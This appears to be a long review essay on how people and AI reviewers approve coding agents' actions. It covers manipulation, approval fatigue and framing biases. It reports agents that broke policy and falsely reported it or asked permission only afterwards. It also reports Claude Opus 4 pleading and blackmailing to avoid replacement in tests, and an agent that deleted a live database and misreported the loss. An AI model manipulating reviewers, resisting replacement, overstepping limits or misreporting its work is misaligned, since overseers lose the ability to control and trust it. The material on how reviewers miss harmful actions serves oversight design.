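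Approving a change is an action, so the results for behaviour are at least as relevant here as the results for opinions, but the effects on behaviour were weaker. In finance, 62% of people who talked to the model with instructed cues staked a bonus on their chosen investment, compared with 60% of those who talked to the model with only a goal and 52% of those who read the cards. In public policy, the model got more people to sign a petition but had no significant effect on donations. In health, it had no significant effect on either kind of commitment. Participants in India were more willing than those in the other two countries to commit to an action on health and policy, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less often, so people can evidently go along with a recommendation without becoming more convinced of it.

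The researchers used a language model to look for eight cues in the policy conversations. These included appeals to guilt and fear, false urgency, false promises, maligning other people, and sowing doubt about the information around the user, but not flattery. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of responses when the model had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal. Fear, maligning and guilt were the most common. In a separate set of conversations with simulated users, the rate was 1.9% for a model with no persuasive goal and 22.3% for one with a covert goal, so a covert goal seems to make a model use these cues more often even without instructions.

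People who encountered appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their minds or act as the model wanted. People were more likely to change their minds when the model maligned others or cast doubt on their sources of information. These are correlations within conversations, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of comparisons they made. The model may also have used fear and guilt mostly when someone was already resisting, which would make these appeals look less effective than they are.

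### Why more manipulation doesn't mean more success

Instructing the model to manipulate people more than tripled the share of its responses that contained a manipulative cue. On public policy, however, it raised the share of people who switched sides only from 46% to 49%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model manipulates and how well it succeeds need to be measured separately.

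Part of the explanation may be that some cues have opposite effects. Suppose that sowing doubt makes a person 10 percentage points more likely to switch sides and a guilt trip makes them 10 points less likely. If a model uses both equally often, the effects cancel out on average, so comparing the total number of cues with how often people switch would not reveal either effect.

The model could also persuade by answering questions, responding to objections and bringing up relevant facts, all selected to favour one side. If most of its influence came from this, adding a few guilt trips would make little difference. Filtering out emotional language would then do little to protect reviewers, since a one-sided but courteous account would get through.

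Obvious pressure can also put people on their guard, while a subtle hint that a colleague is incompetent may pass as information. In code review, an agent might sow doubt by remarking that the security scanner often raises false alarms. A developer who believes this may dismiss the warning that would have led them to the ownership check. Judging by the DeepMind results, this kind of remark deserves more attention than an agent's statement that it will be sad if the developer rejects its work.

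Some of the mismatch may be measurement error. The language model that counted the cues agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples but with human raters on only 57% of borderline ones, and noisy counts make any real relationship look weaker. Shen and colleagues also found weak relationships when they compared existing scores with changes in people's beliefs. Only an overall rating of how persuasive the conversation was correlated significantly, at 0.14, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation.

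Simulated users give quite different results. Of all the strategies in the benchmark by Yue and colleagues, emotional blackmail had the strongest negative correlation with the simulated user's measured resistance (−0.81). The correlation for sycophantic feedback was −0.33. These results may not show that guilt works on people, because the simulated user was GPT-4o, which may be more compliant than a person. A version of GPT-4o also scored both the manipulation and the resistance, so it may have given some conversations low resistance scores partly because they looked manipulative. Where the two conflict, the experiments with people are better evidence about human reviewers, though the benchmark may be a better guide to model reviewers.

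### Machines that ask people not to leave

A robot study comes closer to the situation of someone who has to say no. Aike Horstmann and colleagues (2018) had people complete tasks with Nao, a small humanoid robot, and then told them they could switch it off if they liked. The robot begged about half the participants not to and said it was afraid of the dark. Of the 43 people who heard this, 13 left it on. The other 30 took about twice as long to switch it off as people whose robot had stayed silent. Some of those who left it on said they felt sorry for it, and others said they were respecting its wishes.

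Here an emotional appeal changed what people did, unlike fear and guilt in the policy conversations. But the circumstances favoured the robot, because it had a body and a voice, its plea came as a surprise, and people lost nothing by leaving it on. The web shop's developer has a strong reason to reject the change, because their customers will lose their privacy otherwise. An appeal probably has the most influence when the reviewer sees little at stake in either choice, which unfortunately includes cases where they have underestimated the danger of a harmful action.

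Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) studied a similar moment in commercial products by examining 1,200 farewells in six popular companion apps, where people talk to an AI character as a friend or partner. The apps answered about four in ten goodbyes with a manipulative message. Some messages made the user feel guilty for leaving, some ignored the goodbye, and some hinted at something the user would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such messages increased the number of further exchanges by up to 14 times. The hints worked best because they made people curious. Guilt and neediness also kept people talking, though partly because annoyed users stayed to argue. Some people kept replying out of politeness even when they felt manipulated.

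An angry reply counts as success for a company that measures engagement, but it wouldn't help an agent that needed approval, since an annoyed reviewer is presumably more likely to refuse. People also felt they owed a machine an answer, and that effect does carry over to review. A developer who rejects a change and gets a reply that sounds hurt may feel obliged to explain, then to negotiate, and could end up approving a compromise that still lacks the ownership check.

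Warning people about manipulation doesn't make all of them resist it. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, 238 people chatted with the model while labels exposed its tactics. Of their messages, 40.5% contained no resistance and 4.6% challenged the model's motives. The labels lowered people's opinion of the model's ethics by 0.85 standard deviations, but their intention to follow its advice by only 0.52.

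### When an appeal might be sincere

An agent's appeals, which we have so far treated as noise, may sometimes be true. An agent that writes that it would prefer not to have its work deleted may really have that preference. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon matter morally. A rule that reviewers must disregard every appeal could then lead them to disregard a real interest. Such an appeal is also not manipulative merely because it is emotional. On Noggle's account, manipulation makes someone's emotions fail to match what the situation warrants, and sympathy for a being with something to lose may be warranted.

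Models have written such appeals in tests. In fictional scenarios that Anthropic described when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the model learned that its operators were about to replace it. It tended to email pleas to the decision-makers when it could, and it often resorted to blackmail when it had few other options. The pleas may have reflected a real preference, or the model may have been continuing a familiar kind of story.

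One answer to the objection is that a sincere appeal is usually irrelevant to the decision. Even if the agent cares a great deal about its work on the order page, that doesn't show the page is safe or reduce the harm to customers when strangers can read their orders. The developer can take the agent's interests seriously and still have to reject the change.

Appeals also lose their value as evidence if they influence approvals. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent has an interest in its work being kept. Agents with such an interest would write an appeal 60% of the time, and agents without one would do so 40% of the time. Reading the appeal should then raise the reviewer's estimate to about 14%. If training then rewards appeals because they win approval, both kinds of agent might write them 95% of the time, and reading one should leave the estimate at 10%. An AI system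 with real interests would be worse off, because nobody could tell its reports from those of systems that had learned to say the same thing.

This is a good reason to have such claims considered separately, by people who aren't deciding whether to merge the agent's changes. They could look at evidence beyond the agent's own words, such as whether it reports the same preference when nothing depends on it. As a modest precedent, Anthropic committed in November 2025 to interviewing its models before retiring them, recording any preferences they express about future models, and preserving the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of those it has released publicly.

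The separation works less well when the action under review affects the AI system itself, such as its retraining or deletion, because the reviewer should then also weigh the system's interests, if it has any. A sensible compromise is to let the reviewer stop or pause the system immediately, whatever the system says, and to hold the hearing before anyone does something irreversible. Keeping a copy of the weights makes this much easier. A separate hearing might also become a place to send claims that nobody intends to consider, so the people who run it would need some power to change the outcome.

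### Making it easier to refuse

Reviewers do not yet have the labels that worked so well for Smith and colleagues. Those labels came from the manipulative model's plan, in which it recorded the tactic it was about to use. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model barely agreed with either (a kappa between 0.01 and 0.11). An interface that relied on such a detector would often flag honest agents as manipulative and miss manipulative ones.

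A simpler approach is to keep flattery and emotional appeals away from the decision. If the approval screen consists of the diff, a few fixed fields and facts that software has computed, the agent has no place to put a compliment or a plea. This also removes the agent's opinion of the developer's plan, and the experiments on sycophancy suggest that this matters more than removing a friendly tone. Filtering emotional words out of free text would be a mistake, because some of them belong in an honest warning. A developer needs to know that a command will permanently delete customers' wedding photos, even if that fact is upsetting.

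Refusing should also take as little effort as approving. A reviewer could press a button outside the chat, choose a reason from a short list, and let the software inform the agent. The agent couldn't respond until the rejection was recorded. Nobody has tested this arrangement on reviewers, but it removes the conditions in which people were most polite to computers, and it spares reviewers the kind of exchange that keeps users of companion apps from leaving. A second reviewer who has never talked to the agent and didn't approve the plan would have even less reason to feel disloyal about refusing.

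Agents can also be instructed to leave out praise and state disagreements plainly. Yue and colleagues found that instructions could greatly increase or reduce DeepSeek-V3.2's manipulative behaviour, though they ran this test only on that model. The lesson of the GPT-4o update is that companies training agents should not base rewards on immediate approval alone. They could also consider later outcomes, such as whether the developer had to undo the change or an audit found a problem with it. An agent that praised the plan for the order page and removed the ownership check would then lose its reward once somebody discovered the leak, but agents would still keep rewards for changes whose harm nobody found.

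## When and how often approval is requested

Even if an approval screen gives an agent no way to flatter the reviewer, the agent can influence when and how often the screen appears. It decides how many commands to split a job into, and whether to ask before it starts or when the work is nearly finished. A developer who would have questioned a deleted ownership check first thing in the morning may approve it when it is the sixtieth request of the afternoon.

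### Dozens of prompts in a session

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes with approving many similar requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on this with 1,053 paid professional testers doing coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

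The testers caught 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% of those that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

Fatigue probably explains only a small part of the poor result. Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, and if they had all kept catching them at that early rate, they would have caught about 179 instead of 143. Most of them evidently weren't reading the prompts closely from the start. They may have brought the habit from their own work, or seen little reason for care when the code wasn't theirs and nothing real could break.

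The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, so they could have been more careful than usual or more eager to get through the tasks. No model was trying to get the command approved, so the experiment measured inattention, not the effect of an agent that exploits it. Anthropic also published the result while announcing that auto mode would replace manual approval as the default, so it had a commercial reason to want manual approval to look bad. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomly assigned the number of prompts each tester saw before the dangerous one. If it didn't, the testers who had got through 50 prompts might already have been the fastest clickers, and the fall from 17% to 5% would partly reflect differences between testers.

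In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 99% were harmless. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting a different design, but they usually have to read some of a plan to reject it. A plan comes up once per task and concerns something the developer cares about, whereas a prompt to list a folder's contents gives them little to think about.

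### Why rare dangers are easy to miss

People are more likely to miss a target when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also gave up sooner when tools were rare, which is natural when almost every search finds nothing.

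The effect can be much larger for very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which may explain some of the gap.

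Reading a command is quite different from searching a picture, so these percentages don't transfer directly. But Anthropic's testers were in a similar situation, with one dangerous command in a long run of harmless ones. Unlike the people looking for tools, they hadn't been told there was anything to find. In the browser game described earlier, players knew that some commands were malicious and missed about a third of those. The game and the experiment differ in many other ways, but expecting a threat could well account for much of the difference in results.

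The low-prevalence effect implies that reviewers miss a larger share of harmful actions as agents take fewer of them. Safer agents still reduce the total harm, though reviewers contribute less to preventing it. Suppose that an agent's rate of harmful actions falls from 10% to 1%, and that reviewers miss them at the rates Wolfe and colleagues found. Out of 1,000 actions, the number of harmful ones that get through falls from 16 (100 × 0.16) to 3 (10 × 0.30), a drop of about four fifths.

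Some misses happen because people answer "nothing there" before they have finished looking. Letting them correct their last answer removed the effect in some experiments, but not in others that used realistic X-ray images of luggage. An option to withdraw the last approval is therefore worth having, though it wouldn't help if the approved command had already deleted something.

It is also partly rational to pay less attention after a long run of harmless requests, but the run has to be very long to justify much confidence. If 1.5% of an agent's commands were harmful, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing 200 harmless ones in a row (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a developer who approves 200 commands a week would approve an average of three harmful ones a week. The run may also have included harmful commands that nobody noticed, because most developers would not find out straight away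 that a command had done damage.

### How approval habits change with experience

Over months, reviewers come to approve more of what agents produce. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents on public GitHub projects in 2025, 11,429 reviews in total. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each person's history to 36.8% in the later part. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviewers' experience to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of pull requests written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient towards everyone.

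Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the best explanation. Their main argument is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments (a correlation of −0.56). This evidence is weaker than it seems, because reviewers write comments largely to ask for changes. Someone who receives better code will therefore approve more of it and comment less, even if they review it just as carefully. The agents received updates during the year, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality and can't rule out that it improved.

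Experienced users also choose to see fewer prompts. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which summarises a study by Anthropic, reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That can be sensible if the person is actually watching and can still undo the harm.

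Other evidence suggests that many people want the prompts to stop. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. For 43% of users, the rule covered an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 people who use agents, found that 13 used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts and that only three read the prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking.

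A long run of approvals is therefore weak evidence of what someone wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that people may keep clicking "allow" out of habit or because they need to get on with their work, and argues that software shouldn't treat those clicks as consent to decide for them in future. An assistant that learned its user's preferences this way would treat approvals given while tired as lasting permission.

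### Interruptions

A permission prompt nearly always interrupts the user, because people use agents so that they can do other work while the agent runs. Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *More Harm Than Good?*, examined what happens when security messages interrupt people. According to BYU Marriott's *Why We Disregard Security Warnings*, people paid the most attention to messages that appeared at a natural pause, for example after a video finished or while a page was loading. The researchers attribute this to dual-task interference, the loss of performance when two tasks compete for the same attention. The developer in the web shop might barely look at a command that appears halfway through an email, even if they would read it properly between emails.

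People have long suspected companies of timing announcements for when nobody is paying attention. In 2009 the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Joshua Pollet compared how US share prices responded to earnings announced on Fridays and on other weekdays. The immediate response was about 15% weaker on Fridays, and the delayed response was about 70% stronger, as if investors had caught up later. But Roni Michaely, Amir Rubin and Alexander Vedrashko argued in 2016 that the companies that announce on Fridays differ from the rest and get a muted response to their news on any day. Once they allowed for this, the Friday effect disappeared.

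A dispute over a study of judges is an even better reason to be careful with data of this kind. Shai Danziger and colleagues (2011) examined 1,112 rulings, most of them on parole, by experienced Israeli judges who took two food breaks a day. The share of favourable rulings started each session at about 65%, fell nearly to zero, and returned to about 65% after the break. Many people took this as proof that tired or hungry judges default to refusing.

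Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard then found that the parole cases weren't heard in random order. Prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, usually came at the end of a session. Andreas Glöckner later showed with simulations that judges planning their time could also produce part of the pattern. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will tend to issue quick refusals at that point. Fatigue may still have had some effect, but nobody can tell from these data how much.

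Approval records from agents have the same problem. An agent typically reads files early in a job and changes things later, so the requests at the end of a session differ from those at the start. A company that plotted its developers' approval rate by the hour would learn very little about fatigue unless it also knew what they were approving. Anthropic's experiment avoids this problem because the researchers chose the dangerous command and inserted it themselves.

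### Deadlines and nearly finished work

Time pressure can keep people from acting on a problem they have noticed. John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973) sent 40 theology students to another building to give a short talk, and arranged for each to pass a man slumped and coughing in a doorway. Of the students who had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those told they were late. The groups were small, so the percentages are rough. But some students who hurried past seemed troubled when they arrived, which suggests they had noticed the man and kept going. A developer who sees something odd in a diff ten minutes before a release could likewise approve it anyway.

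Reviewers are also more likely to approve a request made near the end of a job, because of the work already done. Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer (1985) asked people to imagine running an aircraft company that could spend a million dollars on a plane invisible to radar, just after a competitor had started selling a better one. When the project was already 90% complete, 41 of 48 people said they would spend the money. When the company had not yet started, only 10 of 60 did. Economists call this the sunk-cost effect, in which money already spent influences a choice it shouldn't.

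In later experiments, Donald Conlon and Howard Garland separated the money spent on a project from how close it was to completion, and found that closeness to completion mattered more. An agent's work costs little and is easy to redo, so the developer loses hardly anything by rejecting the faster order page. But if the page is finished, tested and due to go live that evening, sending it back over one deleted check may feel like a setback in a way that questioning the plan earlier would not have.

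An agent can end up in this position without a strategy, just by doing the easy parts first and reaching the doubtful part last. Wanting to finish something that is nearly done is often reasonable, since little work remains. The mistake is to let that wish influence the separate judgment of whether strangers will be able to read customers' orders.

### Permission requested after the act

The latest an agent can ask for approval is after it has already acted. Suppose the web shop's agent puts the new order page online and then asks for permission to do so. The developer inspects the diff, notices the missing check and refuses, but customers' orders are already exposed. The developer also has no reason to take the page down, because they think it never went up.

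In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) built pairs of tasks that differed in a single fact, such as a line in a policy, that determined whether the agent was allowed to take an important action. They collected 1,081 cases in which one of three agents had seen that the action wasn't allowed and took it anyway. The agent's final report was false in 70% of the cases where it asked for permission afterwards, compared with 8% of the cases where it didn't ask.

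In one of these episodes, the agent had to bring a company's monthly cloud bill below $5,000. It learned that another team had reserved an expensive group of servers for a demonstration and that nobody was allowed to stop them, but it stopped them anyway. It then noted in its reasoning that it had broken the policy and should ask for permission, and it sent a request worded as if the servers were still running. The owner refused. The final report mentioned the refusal and concluded that the bill couldn't be brought below the target, so a reader would assume that the servers were still on.

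Approvals can be just as misleading. In another episode, the agent stopped two groups of servers, one of which ran the company's live systems, and got permission for both afterwards. Its report listed the approvals before the actions. An auditor who found both approvals would probably conclude that the agent had permission when it acted, unless they compared the times.

In a sample that a separate model labelled without seeing the original labels, 51 of 61 late requests were worded as if the action were still to come. Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main reason for the false reports, because showing the agent an accurate log of its actions just before it wrote the report reduced false reports after late requests only from 80% to 71%.

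The contrast between 70% and 8% overstates how much a reviewer can infer from a late request. Muse-Glimmer asked for approval afterwards in 43% of its violations, and about 70% of its reports were false whether it had asked or not. The other two models, Gemma-4 and gpt-oss, rarely asked afterwards, but when they did, false reports were 11 to 23 times as common. Part of the raw difference is therefore due to most late requests coming from the model that misreported most. After adjusting for the model and the type of task, Fayyazi and colleagues found that false reports were 2.8 times as likely following a late request. A late request is a strong warning sign from an agent whose reports are usually accurate, but it adds almost no information for one like Muse-Glimmer. The study does not show that asking late causes false reports.

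The experiments have other limits. The tools were simulated and let unauthorised actions succeed, which well-configured software would often prevent. The models were fairly small and open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. A language model judged whether the reports were false, and checks suggested that it was right in about nine out of ten of the cases it marked as false. The violations were also uncommon. After reading the decisive fact, Gemma-4 broke the rule in 13% of episodes, and gpt-oss and Muse-Glimmer did so in 5% or fewer.

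Asking beforehand doesn't guarantee honesty either. Fayyazi and colleagues also examined older agents from Anthropic and OpenAI that handled simulated customer-service requests. Before 26% of the changes that broke company policy, the agents told the customer something false that made the change look permissible, such as that a booking was less than 24 hours old. They never did so before the 667 changes that policy allowed.

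### Fewer prompts, with better reasons for each

The obvious response to fatigue is to ask less often. Suppose a session contains 100 prompts, of which ten are risky and evenly spread. If reviewers caught 17% of dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, roughly as in Anthropic's experiment, they would catch 11% on average. If the software asked only about the ten risky actions, they would catch 17%, but still miss 83%. The larger benefit would probably come from the higher prevalence of risky actions, which would rise from 10% to 100% of prompts and give the reviewer more reason to read each one.

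Reducing the number of prompts can also weaken oversight. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group reviewed every action separately. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money and deleting things. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but people with rules blocked about 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% for those who reviewed every action.

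The people with rules chose "ask" 81% of the time, which postponed most of the decisions. They then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, while the other group approved 40%. Some of this gap is a selection effect, since the most cautious people had chosen "never" and didn't see those prompts. But the rules group also allowed more overreach in total, and the experiment doesn't show why. Writing a rule may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. The rules group reported feeling as much in control as everyone else. The session was short, so any benefit from reduced fatigue had little time to appear.

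Asking users to approve larger decisions may work better than general rules. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products in which the user approves a plan instead of each step, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans. However, a plan to "cache the order page" wouldn't reveal the deleted check, and each part of a very large decision gets as little attention as it would in a long diff. A reasonable arrangement is to ask the user to approve the plan once, then ask separately about a short list of actions the organisation has chosen in advance, such as changes to access-control code.

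If people want an "Always Allow" button, the software can at least limit what it covers. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system that confined each such permission to a specific boundary, whereas the ordinary version allowed unrestricted use of the whole tool. Participants used the button more with the bounded system, but each use permitted much less.

Organisations could also plant test requests. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags and telling screeners immediately when they spot one. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of the real displays. When the researchers added displays that always contained a T and gave feedback after them, the students found a larger share of the real targets without raising more false alarms.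 *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven earlier remedies and reports that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but that these increased false alarms.

When Becker and colleagues used two different targets, the extra displays mostly helped people find the target those displays contained. Test requests that only feature commands to wipe a disk would therefore do little to help reviewers notice a deleted ownership check. Other remedies have failed in visual search, including making people wait before answering, so disabling the approve button for five seconds is unlikely to be enough.

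Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, so that nobody sees too many of the same agent's changes, and rechecking long runs of approvals. Neither idea has been tested on this problem, but both are easy to implement.

### Choosing the moment

The research on interruptions supports holding non-urgent requests until the developer reaches a pause. The agent can work on other parts of the job in the meantime. Requests the developer might refuse should come early, before anyone builds on the doubtful part. In the web shop, while the plan is still a paragraph long, the agent should ask who will be able to see the cached pages.

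A request that goes unanswered by its deadline should also never count as approved. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides on agents, advises that software should not treat an operator's unavailability as permission. If nobody answers before a release, the release should go out without the change that needed approval.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, audited ten software frameworks for running agents. In the seven where they could measure it, there was no limit on how many approval requests an agent could send in one run. They recommend capping open requests, merging duplicates, and locking out an agent after repeated refusals. Their own system had such limits, but a flood of requests still got harmful actions approved 45–60% of the time. That test used a simulated approver who tires, so the figure depends on how the researchers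 modelled fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) also relies on a simulated fatigue curve, and no study has yet fitted one to real reviewers.

### Approving one exact action

An approval can also cause problems later if it covers more than the reviewer had in mind or remains valid after things have changed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this authorization decay. Permission that made sense at the first step of a job may be far too broad by the fiftieth. Automated reviewers have the same problem. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, when its classifier wrongly allowed an action, it had usually identified the danger but treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent to the new action.

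Under European payment rules, the code that confirms an online payment must be tied to the amount and the recipient. The payer must see both, and changing either makes the code invalid. Approval of an agent's actions can work the same way. Software records the proposed action in full and computes a fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if any detail changes. The software, not the agent, writes out those details for the reviewer. The approval stores the fingerprint, the reviewer's identity and an expiry time. Just before the action runs, the software computes the fingerprint again, checks that the circumstances are still the same, and blocks the action if anything differs. It also marks the approval as used, which prevents it from authorising a second action.

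In UT Austin's example, an agent publishes a make-up quiz. The approval covers the particular student, the opening and closing times, the fingerprint of the questions, and the condition that nobody has attempted the quiz yet. The approval expires after 15 minutes. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes an approval record with much the same contents, plus the version of the rules under which someone granted the approval.

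In many current products, what runs can differ from what the reviewer approved. Kodathala and colleagues could measure this in eight frameworks, four of which allowed what ran to change after the approval. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examined 17 published security flaws that vendors had since fixed. In 12, the product did something beyond what the approval named, displayed or recorded. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after a script, a setting or something similar had changed.

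Short expiry times lead to more prompts, because the software must ask again whenever an approval expires. If it asks too often, people will go back to "Always Allow", so it makes sense to reserve exact, short-lived approvals for actions that are hard to reverse or affect other people. Even an exact approval guarantees only that the software runs what the reviewer approved, not that the reviewer read the request.

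### Showing whether the action has already run

Late requests are possible because the agent decides when to ask. The most reliable fix is for the software to hold each risky action and send the request itself, so that the action can't run until someone has answered. Where that isn't possible, each request should use the execution log, not the agent's account, to show whether and when the action ran.

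If the action has already run, it is too late to approve or refuse it, and the reviewer has to decide instead whether to undo it and whom to tell. The reviewer can't rely on the agent's word alone for this decision either. In July 2025, an agent on the programming platform Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything, and wrongly told the owner that it couldn't be restored. For the web shop, a line above the request reading "online since 14:05" would be enough for the developer to take the page down before reading further.

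## When the reviewer is another AI model

A model reviewer avoids most of the timing problems that affect people. Requests don't interrupt other work, and it processes the sixtieth request the same way as the first. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, while the classifier's catch rate did not fall.

Anthropic also compared the verdicts command by command. The classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. If every command had needed approval from both, the catch rate would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who approves prompts with little attention adds almost nothing to the classifier's protection, though an attentive person might add much more.

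### How hard the reviewer works

A model can still review carelessly, because the people who deploy it decide how much work it does before it answers. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three current Claude models as reviewers of 90 patches (proposed fixes) that agents had written for Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a recheck of every label. The reviewers could read the whole project and run their own tests, but they saw no messages from the agents that had written the patches.

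At low effort, Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches, Sonnet 5.5 accepted 65% and Haiku 5.5 accepted 78%. At high effort, the figures were 45%, 49% and 51%, although the drop for Sonnet could be due to chance. An Opus review cost about nine cents on average, so saving money is a poor reason for most companies to choose the lowest setting.

Flattery and misleading summaries can't explain these misses, since the reviewers had none to read. A model can inspect every line and still fail to notice what is wrong, though many of these misses may not be real failures. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked, and without those patches the experiment no longer shows a clear benefit from more effort.

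### Wording, reputation and earlier verdicts

Models also respond to framing. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether pieces of code were safe or vulnerable, and varied only the text around the code. In one pair of prompts, they credited the code to either a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer. In another, they noted either that approving safe code keeps work moving or that missing a flaw can lead to a breach. In a third, they reported that an automated analysis had marked the code as safe or as vulnerable.

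The paper reports average susceptibility of 33.2% to framing, 23.5% to an earlier verdict (anchoring) and 18.4% to the author's reputation (the halo effect). The raw differences in detection are easier to interpret, and the table gives them in percentage points. Each is the percentage of 435 vulnerable C and C++ snippets that the models flagged with the alarming text minus the percentage they flagged with the reassuring text.

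| Model | Author's reputation | Stated consequences | Earlier verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models (average) | 18 | 29 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | −4 | 21 | −9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | 14 | 28 |

A negative number means the model flagged more flaws when the text was reassuring. GPT-5.2, for example, caught slightly more flaws in code credited to the security engineer. The average can also be near zero even when the text affects individual verdicts. With Claude, changing the credited author altered the verdict on 27 vulnerable snippets, 12 in one direction and 15 in the other.

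The statement about consequences moved every model in the expected direction. The reassuring version lowered detection by an average of 25 points compared with a neutral prompt, while the warning about a breach made almost no difference. Instructions for a model reviewer should therefore not mention the benefits of approving quickly.

Alarming text increased false alarms about as much as it increased detection. In the reputation test, 49–55% of the snippets that models flagged were vulnerable, about what random flagging would achieve, since half of all the snippets were vulnerable. So the experiment measures how readily models flag code more than how well they analyze it. The models also had to explain each verdict in ten words or fewer, and newer versions have since replaced the commercial models.

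Reputation had about twice as much effect on flaws that require following the program's logic (17 points on average) as on flaws with a recognisable pattern (9 points). A missing ownership check is probably the harder kind, because the rest of the code looks normal.

### Order, length, tone and citations

Some well-known biases have faded in newer models. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran the same tests on two judges from 2024 (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each judge chose the better of two answers. The researchers then changed something that shouldn't matter and measured:

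excess = share of verdicts that changed − share that changed when they just repeated the prompt

The subtraction is necessary because models aren't perfectly consistent. On one set of questions, the 2026 judges repeated their own verdicts 91–98% of the time.

Swapping the order of the answers produced an excess of 37% and 21% in the 2024 judges, but at most 6% in the 2026 judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, while all five 2026 judges marked down a good answer when it was padded. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which used older models, found that most preferred longer answers but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. A long-winded report could therefore help an agent with one reviewer and hurt it with another.

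Emotional tone and citations affected the 2026 judges as much as the older ones. Both tended to count against an answer, which suggests that an agent's plea might backfire with a model reviewer, and that an honest but alarmed warning might get less credit than it deserves. The evidence for both possibilities is indirect, because these judges compared answers to questions rather than deciding whether to approve actions. The citations were also invented, so distrusting them may have been good judgement. Rewriting an answer in an angry or fearful tone may also have made it less clear.

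Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. All eight were sensitive to order, and five were swayed by a claim that most people preferred one answer. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Companies may still be tempted to use these models to check every action an agent takes, because the 2026 judges cost about 37 times as much.

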